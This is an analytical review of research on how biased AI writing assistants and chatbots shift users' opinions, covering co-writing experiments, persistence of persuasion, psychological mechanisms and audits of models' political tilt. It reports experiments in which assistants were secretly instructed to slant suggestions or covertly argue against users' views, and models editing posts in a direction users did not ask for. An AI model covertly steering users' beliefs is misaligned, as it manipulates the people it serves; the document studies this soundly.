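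Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* describes the influence as consistent across topics and political leanings, but the sample was too small to establish much more than a general pattern. Each of the four issues had about 270 participants. If the researchers divided them equally among four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, assistant with a warning, assistant with an explanation afterwards), each group had fewer than 70. Even with a good baseline measure of opinion, a comparison between two groups of 70 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.34 standard deviations. Pooling the assisted groups helps a little, but the experiment could not show that people moved as far on the death penalty as on genetically modified organisms, where opinions may be less settled.

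### Warnings did not help much, if at all

Neither warning participants about the bias before the task nor explaining it afterward reduced the shift in their opinions. Telling people about the bias should help if they are influenced because they don't notice it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, had expected this to work, partly because similar warnings have reduced the influence of misinformation.

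Williams-Ceci told PsyPost both that the messages had not "made any dent" and that they "didn't reliably reduce" the influence. The second wording is safer because the experiment could have missed a small reduction. With four equal groups of about 270 and a good baseline, it had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 0.17 standard deviations. If the full shift was about a third of a standard deviation, the researchers would probably have noticed a warning that cut it in half but missed one that cut it by a quarter.

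The content of a warning may matter too. Science News compares the one in the experiment to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice like that gives users a reason to be generally cautious, but they still have to judge each suggestion while trying to finish their own sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better next to the biased suggestion. That seems worth testing, though a product could show such a warning only if its developer already knew which suggestions were biased.

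Telling participants afterwards that the assistant had been biased did not reverse the shift in their opinions. This is troubling because researchers who deceive participants usually debrief them, assuming that this undoes any harm.

### People who accepted none of the words

Roughly 30% of people in the first experiment accepted none of the assistant's words, but as a group their opinions still seem to have shifted. If reading the suggestions is enough to shift opinions, users can't avoid the influence just by declining the text.

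These people probably disagreed with the assistant more than most to begin with, so the comparison likely understates how far they moved. Bhat and colleagues add some support. Across 1,291 co-writing sessions, the topics of the suggestions still predicted the topics of the finished post after the researchers controlled for text that writers accepted directly. Writers seem to pick up an idea and put it in their own words, though part of the link could arise because the model tends to follow the writer's topic.

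If the three groups in the experiment were equal in size, the 30% were only about 150 people, so any estimate for them is imprecise. Some of them will have read every suggestion and rejected it, while others may have typed steadily and hardly looked at the grey text. If many of them hardly looked at it, it is harder to explain how the assistant shifted their opinions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain their influence. The abstract of the later version goes further and attributes part of the influence to people including biased viewpoints in their own writing. This could explain the influence on people who accepted no suggestions only if their essays leaned towards the assistant's position anyway. Judges could check this by rating those essays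 separately. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that suggestions can influence people who decline them, but not that accepting a suggestion makes no difference.

### Has anyone else found it?

Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman all worked on both papers that report the main results. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments, and nobody appears to have tested whether co-writing shifts what people believe in a language other than English. This is no reason to dismiss the results, which come from three large randomized experiments with different topics and models. But the experiments share much of their method, and an independent team might find a weakness that the original researchers missed.

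The closest independent evidence on beliefs comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes software that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which some policy risk affects them personally. Whenever the writer pauses, the software suggests a continuation, which the writer can accept with the tab key. In one preregistered experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life. The comparison group used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, so the presence of an assistant alone cannot explain a difference in opinion between the groups.

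Support for science funding rose by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.24), while support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82). The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites, which they considered a less polarizing subject, but they also changed the questions between the experiments. The first experiment measured policy attitudes with two questions, and the second used seven sliders that left more room for high scores. People who knew little about science funding moved by 0.21 standard deviations, while the effect on the others was close to zero.

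Neither result confirms or contradicts the earlier ones. The interval for science funding includes both zero and 0.2, which is about the size of the shift on social media. The much larger effect on satellites came from a personal story about a frightening event, and the task itself told people what to write about, so they didn't need to be nudged into describing the damage. These experiments suggest that the size of a shift depends heavily on the issue and on how much people already know about it, so an average from one topic is a poor guide to the shift on another.

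There is stronger independent evidence that an assistant's bias gets into the text. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some could consult a chat assistant that based its advice on experience and skills, and some had an assistant with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. A classifier then measured the share of sentences in each essay that were "agentic", meaning they described ambition, independence or achievement rather than warmth and cooperation.

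Without an assistant, this share was 0.12 higher in essays about men than in essays about women. With the neutral assistant the gap was 0.03, and with the biased one it was 0.24. When the models wrote such essays on their own, the gap was 0.02 for the neutral model and 0.34 for the biased one. So about two-thirds of the difference between the models reappeared in the students' essays, even though the students wrote the final text themselves. Nearly all of this difference came from weaker descriptions of women. The experiment did not measure whether the students' beliefs about women changed.

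Hossain and colleagues also discuss a 2023 German-language study by Wambsganss and colleagues, who found no significant gender bias in peer reviews that students wrote with AI suggestions. But the suggestions showed no measurable bias either, so the study couldn't show whether a biased assistant would have changed the reviews.

| Experiment | People | Main comparison | Effect on the text | Effect on reported opinion |
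|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, social media | 1,506 | No assistant | d = 0.5 | d = 0.22 and 0.19 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, standardized testing | 1,485 | No assistant | Towards the assistant's side | Nearly 0.5 points on a five-point scale |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, four issues | 1,097 | No assistant, with earlier baseline | Towards the assistant's side | Towards the assistant's side; control group unchanged |
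| Ashkinaze and colleagues, science funding | 1,007 | Co-writing on an unrelated subject | None reported | 0.10 standard deviations, not significant |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, satellites | 894 | Co-writing on an unrelated subject | None reported | 0.67 standard deviations |
| Hossain and colleagues, career plans | 123 | Neutral assistant | Gender gap of 0.24 against 0.03 | Not measured |

### How long does a shift last?

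No study appears to have followed up users of a biased writing assistant weeks or months later. Jakesch and colleagues describe the shift in their participants' opinions as "likely transient", which is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how long it lasted. The closest evidence comes from conversations with chatbots.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers contacted them again in September 2026, and 2,782 people answered, after a median of ten months. The models had at first shifted opinions by 12.9 points. By the follow-up, 1.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of the original shift. The effect of the human persuaders had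 fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

If a writing assistant's effect faded at the same rate, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.03 in ten months. Detecting that would take about 20,000 people per group, or 10,000 with a good baseline measurement, which may help explain the lack of a follow-up.

The effect of co-writing may fade at a different rate, however. The models in these conversations made about 37 checkable claims each, over a median of 14 minutes, and people might remember a striking fact for months. A writing assistant offers a few sentences, mostly familiar points, so its effect could disappear sooner. It could also last longer, because the user ends up with a text in their own name, which they may have to defend. People can also use a real assistant again the next day, whereas these conversations took place only once.

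In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media, the subject of the first co-writing experiment, with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the figure for co-writing, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. This suggests that roughly half of such a shift can last a few weeks, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true share could be much lower or close to all of it.

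The main experiment tested whether covert persuasion builds up with repeated use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed it. The covert chatbot shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten users of the covert chatbot never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about economics.

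This is a serious objection to extrapolating from single sessions, but it applies less directly to a writing assistant. A chatbot has to work basic income into the conversation, whereas an inline suggestion appears when the user is already writing about the issue. Most people may rarely write about politics, though, which would limit the opportunities for such suggestions.

Writing itself can have lasting effects without any AI. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), some participants wrote from the perspective of people they disagreed with. By the study's measure, the stance of about 68% of them had improved right after the task, and 46% still showed an improvement at the follow-up. About 14% of those who wrote from their own perspective showed an improvement at the follow-up, but the difference between the groups' rates was not statistically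 significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Unlike most users of a biased assistant, the participants who argued the other side also knew they were doing so.

A direct test of whether the shift in opinion lasts would be fairly simple to run. After their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues invited participants from the main study and its pilots back for a debriefing, which 1,469 people completed. Asking the survey question again at the start of that session would have given a first measure of whether the shift persisted. With about 500 people per group, though, it would probably have detected the shift only if it had hardly faded.

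## Why would a suggestion change what the writer believes?

Nobody knows yet. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that the team had not designed its experiments to identify a psychological mechanism, and the social media experiment couldn't identify one either. The best way to prevent the effect depends on the mechanism. If suggestions work by supplying new facts, an assistant that offers facts on both sides should prevent most of the effect. If they work by interrupting people who have not yet thought of their own reasons, changing when the suggestions appear may help more.

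Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how people's opinions follow what they say and write, so they already had several explanations to offer.

### Learning from the assistant, or deferring to it

The simplest explanation is that suggestions contain arguments the writer hadn't considered. One interviewee told Bhat and colleagues that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. If so, people who know little about an issue should change their opinions the most, as they did in the experiment on science funding. Reading the same arguments in a list should also persuade people about as much as seeing them while writing.

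The list worked less well in the death-penalty study, so new information is probably not the whole explanation. Jakesch and colleagues also object that good arguments should win people over gradually, whereas the posts in their experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and by about the same amount throughout. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the posts show only the opinions that writers expressed, and a one-sided opening may be a sentence that the assistant suggested and the writer accepted. To find out how beliefs develop, researchers would have to stop writers at different points and ask them what they believe.

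Jakesch and colleagues also argue that people who didn't notice the assistant's slant were probably not just weighing its arguments consciously. But a person can learn a true fact from a slanted source without noticing the slant.

People may also defer to the assistant because it sounds like an expert. In the social media experiment, 84% of participants whose view the assistant shared called it knowledgeable, and few of those it opposed disputed its expertise. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees thought the suggestions read like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and began accepting them without reading to the end. If deference causes the shift, a warning that the assistant is biased should reduce it, but the warnings in the death-penalty study had no detectable effect. The expertise ratings are also hard to interpret because participants gave them after writing, when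 anyone the assistant had persuaded had a reason to think well of it.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether politeness might explain the shift in opinions, since people sometimes treat computers as they treat each other. But they had presented the assistant as a tool without a personality, and participants' comments gave little sign that anyone felt obliged to go along with it.

### Believing what one has written

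If a list of arguments really does persuade less than autocomplete, something about the act of writing probably matters. Irving Janis and Bert King found an early example of this in 1954. According to the summary of their work in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), people who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved towards that view, and moved further than people who only heard the speech.

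Psychologists call one explanation *biased scanning*. People preparing a case for one side search their memory for reasons to support it, and those reasons then come to mind more easily when they have to give an opinion. A suggestion can direct this search even if the writer rejects its wording, which could explain why the opinions of people who accepted no suggestions still seem to have shifted. Biased scanning could also explain why warning people about bias seems not to prevent the shift, since a warning doesn't supply the missing reasons for the other side, and why reading a list of arguments seems to have less effect, since readers don't have to search their memory. One difficulty is that writing with an assistant takes much less effort than improvising a speech, so writers may do less of this searching. If the explanation is right, people who develop a suggested idea in their own words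 should shift more than people who just press the tab key to accept it.

Festinger and Carlsmith preferred another explanation, *cognitive dissonance*. This is the discomfort people feel when something they have done conflicts with what they believe, and they can relieve it by changing the belief. In their experiment, students who had finished a dull task were paid $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task more favourably. In this account, $20 was reason enough to lie, while students paid only $1 had to find some other way to make sense of what they had said. Dissonance therefore predicts that people who write something they disagree with will feel uncomfortable and shift their beliefs, and that they will shift more when they feel free to refuse.

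Daryl Bem's 1965 self-perception theory explains the change without assuming that the writer feels discomfort. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, people learn their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour and the circumstances around it, and they rely on this more when their inner sense of what they think is weak. A person with no firm view of social media might look at the favourable post they have just written about it and conclude that they like social media. The theory predicts the largest shifts among undecided people, and a smaller shift when people discover an outside reason for what they wrote. Telling participants afterwards that the assistant was biased gave them such a reason, but the shift persisted. They may still have considered the text their own, since people who write with these assistants mostly feel in control of the result.

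In a 1978 study of what they called "saying is believing", Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked students to describe a person to a reader who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the reader, and their own later memories and impressions of the person tended to match what they had written. Everyone in the social media experiment wrote for the same imaginary Reddit readers, so a wish to suit the audience can't explain the differences between groups. But a writer's memory could still come to match a post that the assistant had slanted. That would fit the finding that participants misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's, though self-perception predicts the same mistake.

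### A test of dissonance in 39 laboratories

Dissonance theory makes an unusually clear prediction about free choice, which psychologists have now tested on a large scale. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a type of experiment in which researchers get people to argue against their own view. The 1983 study they built on had only 30 participants and reported a very large effect (d = 2.40). The replication recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822.

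In nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees, which most of them strongly opposed. One group was told to write arguments for the rise. A second group was asked to do the same, but the experimenter reminded them that the task was voluntary and asked for their agreement. A third group also heard that the task was voluntary, but wrote about other policies that the university should look into. Students had up to five minutes to write. Most had given their opinion of higher fees in a survey at least a week earlier.

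| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Support before | Support after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for higher fees, with a reminder that it was voluntary | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Argued for higher fees, without the reminder | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

Free choice made no detectable difference to students' final opinions (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), although the reminder did make them feel freer. This counts against the usual version of dissonance theory, in which people change their minds because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

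Students who argued for higher fees under free choice ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26, 0.18 to 0.34). Measured as change from the earlier survey, the effect was 0.31. These results fit a simpler version of dissonance theory, in which the conflict between essay and belief is enough to change the belief. But biased scanning also predicts an effect of writing, and gives no reason to expect free choice to matter.

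The students who wrote about other policies moved up by 0.47 points without arguing for higher fees, perhaps because their opinions started so near the bottom of the scale that they had little room to fall. Without this group for comparison, the raw change would have made the essay's effect look about twice as large.

Vaidis and colleagues also asked about discomfort. On a five-point scale, students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted while writing (2.61 and 2.66) than the others (1.89). Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no conflict. However, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to higher fees, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort had changed their minds. Neither result is conclusive, because self-perception could still work on people who feel uncomfortable, and the firmest opponents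 probably felt the most conflicted and were also the hardest to persuade.

Critics replied that even the students without the reminder felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) answers that nine earlier studies reported the classic effect even though their low-choice groups felt even freer. It agrees that one failed replication doesn't disprove dissonance theory, which also rests on other kinds of experiment. But most of the earlier experiments of this type that it lists had 10 to 30 people per group, so the evidence that free choice matters was never very strong.

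The replication makes the results on writing assistants less surprising. Arguing one side for five minutes without AI shifted opinions by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about a fifth in the social media experiment. The result on free choice also suggests that feeling in control does little to protect users from such shifts.

Still, dissonance itself doesn't fit most co-writing well. The students knew they were arguing against their own view, while people using an assistant mostly accept suggestions they can agree with. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position and "was fine with it".

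### How suggestions interrupt a writer

To learn what happens while people write, Bhat and colleagues spent 30 to 45 minutes reviewing the replay with each of their 19 interviewees. The interviewer paused it at important moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking and had planned to write.

In most psychological models, writing starts with a search of memory, and the interviewees started that way too. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another of his wife, who had lost friends over politics on social media. When they paused, a suggestion appeared, and they started judging it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one interviewee, a trained writer who tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

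Judging a sentence takes less effort than composing one, and some interviewees accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict their argument. They then edited the text and built on it. One accepted the claim that "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because he wasn't sure the benefits outweighed the harms, and supported the rest from personal experience. Rejected suggestions also had an influence, as two interviewees wrote counterarguments to points the assistant had raised. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*, in which writers ask whether they agree with a suggestion instead of what they think about the topic.

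This helps explain why people feel in control of text that an assistant has steered. They can refuse any suggestion, but they don't choose which ideas the assistant offers. One interviewee came close to describing biased scanning, recalling that after a critical suggestion "I started thinking less about the pros".

Interviews like these can suggest possible explanations but can't test them. One of the standard questions was "What did this suggestion make you think?", which assumes that the suggestion had some effect. The interviewees' experiences also varied, and three of the 19 found the assistant constantly intrusive.

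The logs of 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment give firmer evidence of interruption. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, after roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated from the control group's pauses that suggestions would have been on that group's screens for only 72 seconds. People with an assistant therefore paused for about 40 seconds longer, and probably spent that time reading.

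### Do suggested topics reappear in people's own words?

Bhat and colleagues traced ideas through the logs by having a language model sort the text and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and staying in touch with family. They then compared how often the assistant suggested each topic with how much people wrote about it. They repeated the analysis without the words people had accepted directly from the suggestions.

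| Measure | All text | Text people typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each percentage point of suggestions about it | 0.64 points (95% interval 0.55 to 0.72) | 0.24 points (0.17 to 0.32) |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 (4.14 to 4.72) | 1.95 (1.79 to 2.11) |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

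By the first measure, about three-eighths of the association remains after removing the accepted text (0.24 / 0.64). If 20% of people would have raised a topic anyway, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that share to 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 raises it to 29%.

Bhat and colleagues say that their work is "not strictly causal", and there are several reasons to think these figures overstate the assistant's influence. The model based its suggestions on what people had already typed. People who wrote more also tended to see more suggestions, so suggestions and words would be correlated even if nobody had read the suggestions. Some topics are so obvious that a person and a language model would both raise them independently. The first measure also has only 40 data points, one for each topic with each of the two assistants.

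Comparing the two assistants avoids most of these problems, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch. So the assistant's slant affected which topics people covered. Limiting the comparison to the words people typed themselves would better test whether suggested ideas spread beyond the accepted text.

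Even a strong result would only show that suggestions affect which topics people write about. This analysis would count the interviewees who argued against a suggestion as influenced, because they wrote about its topic. The logs make it plausible that suggestions steer what people think about while writing, but someone still has to test whether this changes what they believe.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

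Researchers could test these explanations by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They could start by disabling the tab key, so that people see the suggestions but can't accept them with a keystroke. If people change their minds because of what they have written, the shift should shrink, since fewer of the assistant's sentences would end up in their posts. If new information or deference is responsible, reading the suggestions should be enough to change their opinions. Biased scanning might predict a larger shift, because people would have to put the ideas into their own words. Judges would also need to rate the posts, in case people retyped the suggestions.

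Another version would withhold suggestions until people had listed their own ideas. Röttger and colleagues used a similar order when they studied how readers perceive assisted text. Their writers rated a political proposition, gave their reasons in at least two bullet points and wrote a full paragraph, all before seeing the model's version. If suggestions change opinions by cutting short people's search for ideas, this order should reduce the shift, though information that is new to them should still persuade. But listing reasons may also commit people to a position, which would reduce the shift too. A further group could state a position without giving reasons, to show how much of the reduction comes from commitment alone.

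Reminding people of their earlier opinion could distinguish dissonance from self-perception. As Greenwald (1975) explains, dissonance theory predicts more change after a reminder, because the conflict becomes harder to ignore, while self-perception theory predicts less, because people who can recall their opinion don't need to infer it. Greenwald doubted that such tests could settle the dispute, since supporters of either theory can usually explain an unfavorable result. For the same reason, researchers should preregister their predictions.

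To test deference, researchers could tell some people that the suggestions came from a specialist and others that the same suggestions came from a basic keyboard program. The table shows roughly how each change should affect the opinion shift. These predictions are debatable because none of the theories was about writing assistants.

| Explanation | No way to accept suggestions | Own ideas first | Reminder of earlier opinion | Less credible source |
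|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Deference | Similar | Similar | Similar | Smaller |
| Biased scanning | Similar or larger | Smaller | Similar | Similar |
| Dissonance | Smaller | Larger | Larger | Similar |
| Self-perception | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Similar |
| Saying is believing | Smaller | Unclear | Unclear | Similar |

Researchers could also improve the static list by matching the timing of autocomplete. They could show each person a replay of someone else's session, much as Bhat and colleagues did in their interviews. The viewer would see the same suggestions at the same moments but write nothing. If viewers' opinions shifted as much as writers' did, that would be evidence against the explanations that depend on writing.

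These experiments would need many participants. Suppose researchers want to know whether listing ideas first halves a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. They need people with and without an assistant for each version of the task, because listing ideas could change opinions by itself. The result is then a difference between two differences, which has twice the variance of a simple comparison between groups of the same size:

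2 × 15.7 / 0.1² = 3,140 people per group

That is more than 12,500 people in four groups. A cheaper design would replace the groups without an assistant with groups whose assistant leans the other way. In the social media experiment, the two assisted groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, so halving that gap would be a change of 0.2:

2 × 15.7 / 0.2² = 785 people per group

The total falls to about 3,100. With a baseline measured weeks earlier that correlates at 0.7 with the final answers, it falls to about 1,600, only slightly more than took part in the social media experiment.

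## Do ordinary assistants push users' text in one direction?

Researchers gave the assistants in the co-writing experiments hidden instructions to take a side. Companies that sell writing assistants have little reason to do that, so how much the experiments matter outside the laboratory depends partly on what models write without such instructions.

In tests, ordinary assistants often push users' text in one direction. But this effect depends heavily on how the request names the issue, and some of it seems to come from a tendency to write favourably about whatever the user brings up.

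### Auditing a model without its users

Researchers can study this without recruiting any writers. They collect requests like those that people really make, send them to a model, and have people or a classifier score the stance of each output. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, and because small changes in wording matter, they need many outputs on each issue. The average is the model's tilt:

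tilt = share of texts in favour − share of texts against

If 60% of a model's essays support a policy, 15% oppose it and the rest are balanced, the tilt is 0.45. A tilt of zero can mean that every essay is balanced or that supportive and opposing essays cancel out, so it helps to report the shares as well.

When a user asks for a rewrite, the text already has a stance. Researchers score that stance before and after the edit, and the average change in score is the directional bias.

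### Drafts on 212 issues

To build *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) filtered 1.77 million opening messages from public collections of chatbot conversations down to about 8,700 that asked for help writing about a political issue. Annotators replaced the issue in each message with a blank but kept the misspellings and odd phrasing, which left 3,916 different templates, such as "write a blog about". The team also drew 212 issues from the conversations and worded each one neutrally ("capitalism"), positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every template with every wording of every issue gives 2.49 million prompts.

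The test used a sample of 1,000 templates and eight models that were current in November 2024. When the issues were worded neutrally, every model had a majority stance, which could be neutral, on more than 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, and was mostly neutral on 69 of them and clearly for or against on the other 111.

Some of that is what nearly everyone would want, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, and Americans disagree about both. For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of them. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost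 evenly split, while the models opposed it with a tilt of about −0.5. Röttger and colleagues warn that these 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

Models from different companies took very similar stances. The clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen, a Chinese model, described the country's political system more favourably than the others did. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) tested 60 American and Chinese issues with prompts in English and Chinese. The stance depended on both the language of the request and the country of the model's developer, so an audit in English may be a poor guide to what Chinese-speaking users get.

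People who ask for a particular side usually get it. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when prompted for the positive side, and mostly negative texts on 197 when prompted for the negative side. But it was harder to steer against its default, and it often added unrequested points for the other side. The default stance probably matters most for people who haven't decided what to say.

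### Agreeing with the question in Sweden

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from online voting guides, which match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined these with 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish and collected about 146,000 usable responses from six models in July and August. The table shows how many of the 107 propositions each model mostly supported, treated neutrally or opposed when the prompt was neutral.

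| Model | Mostly one of the two supportive categories | Mostly neutral | Mostly opposed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

No model mostly argued against any proposition, even though the list included lowering taxes, taxing wealth and leaving the European Union. This is probably because the "neutral" prompts weren't very neutral. One asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which a helpful assistant will write whichever way it leans.

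Two propositions about legal gender help to separate this agreeableness from a political lean. One would introduce a third legal gender, which is a progressive proposal, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act, which is a conservative one. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), five of the models averaged 0.83 on the first and 0.79 on the second, so they tended to support both. Grok scored −0.46 and 1.92. If the two proposals were exact opposites, half the difference between the scores would measure a conservative lean, and half their sum would measure agreeableness:

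five other models: lean = (0.79 − 0.83) / 2 = −0.02; agreeableness = (0.79 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.81

Grok: lean = (1.92 + 0.46) / 2 = 1.19; agreeableness = (1.92 − 0.46) / 2 = 0.73

They aren't exact opposites, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the other five models mostly followed the wording, while Grok followed it and also leaned conservative. Grok also supported several restrictive proposals on migration and crime more than the others did.

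All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that agrees with most statements will tend to look close to whichever party does the same. Bruinsma and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the responses, and had not finished checking its labels against human ones.

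### Neutral requests are hard to write

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) measured how much the wording of a request can distort an audit. It compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the style of real ones. Human annotators judged Claude's prompts about as realistic as real prompts. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT 5.4 mini's responses to neutral prompts on six contested topics were on average 0.48 points from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the realistic prompts. For writing tasks about climate change, the figures were 1.56 and 0.06.

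The phrases that filled the templates caused much of the difference. One of them was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model seems to have treated as criticism of Russia. Some issue names in IssueBench may have a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini's most consistently positive texts included those on "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", which few people would ask an assistant to argue against.

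This doesn't show that IssueBench's tilts would shrink by the same amount, because Chalkidis wrote his own phrases for the templates. His realistic prompts may also understate the tilt, because Claude had instructions to make the neutral ones even-handed, and a user who sounds even-handed is likely to get a balanced answer. Real requests probably fall between the templates and these prompts.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) supports the idea that format matters. It gave a model the beginnings of sentences to complete, a task closer to inline suggestion than writing an essay is. The model mostly continued with a balanced list of perspectives. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have found a left-wing lean partly because they made models choose between fixed answers.

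However, a text can mention both sides and still favour one. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measured which arguments a response covers, which it puts first and which it develops at length. Averaged over 28 topics, each of the eight models leaned libertarian on social issues and left on economic ones by all three measures. A classifier that sorts whole texts into "for", "against" and "balanced" would miss much of this.

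### Edits that should keep the user's opinion

When an assistant edits a user's text, researchers can compare the result with the original, so they don't have to decide what a neutral request looks like. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models either to turn an argument into a post or to improve an existing post, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years. The models had a hidden instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

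The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five classifiers per topic. If x is the score of the original and y the score of the edited version, the movement is y − x. A positive average could simply reflect a sample with more supporters than opponents, if editing made everyone more emphatic. The researchers therefore sampled both sides in balanced numbers. An invented example shows what they were looking for:

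- Posts in favour move from 0.70 to 0.85, a change of +0.15.
- Posts against move from 0.30 to 0.25, a change of −0.05.
- The average change is (0.15 − 0.05) / 2 = +0.05.

Here editing makes both sides more emphatic by 0.10, and also moves everyone 0.05 towards "in favour". The second number is the directional bias.

To estimate it, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that allows for groups of related measurements:

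y − x = average bias + effect of the original stance + effect of this post + effect of this request + remaining variation

The analysis needed the terms for the post and the request because it used three wordings of the request and five responses to each. Each post therefore had up to 15 edited versions, which are not independent of each other, just as sentences by the same writer are not.

The researchers report detailed results for improving posts with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. It moved posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics, and against atheism on the sixth. Other models showed similar patterns, though the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, since users would probably notice those, but including them gave similar results.

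The five topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the same model made posts more favourable to two opponents in the same election. That looks more like the positivity that Arnold and colleagues found in restaurant reviews than a party preference. It could still have political consequences, because moving everyone towards "in favour" on abortion or feminism helps one side.

Some of the movement may also come from style. The classifiers score a post by its similarity to typical human posts for and against the topic. If opponents of feminism tend to write more crudely than supporters, for example, removing the crude language could raise the score without changing the argument. A similar effect might explain the result on atheism, if warm, polished prose resembles religious posts. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to adopt more conservative viewpoints, the movement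 in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so the scores probably don't measure only style, but polishing could still shift them somewhat.

### Why a model's stated opinion is a poor guide

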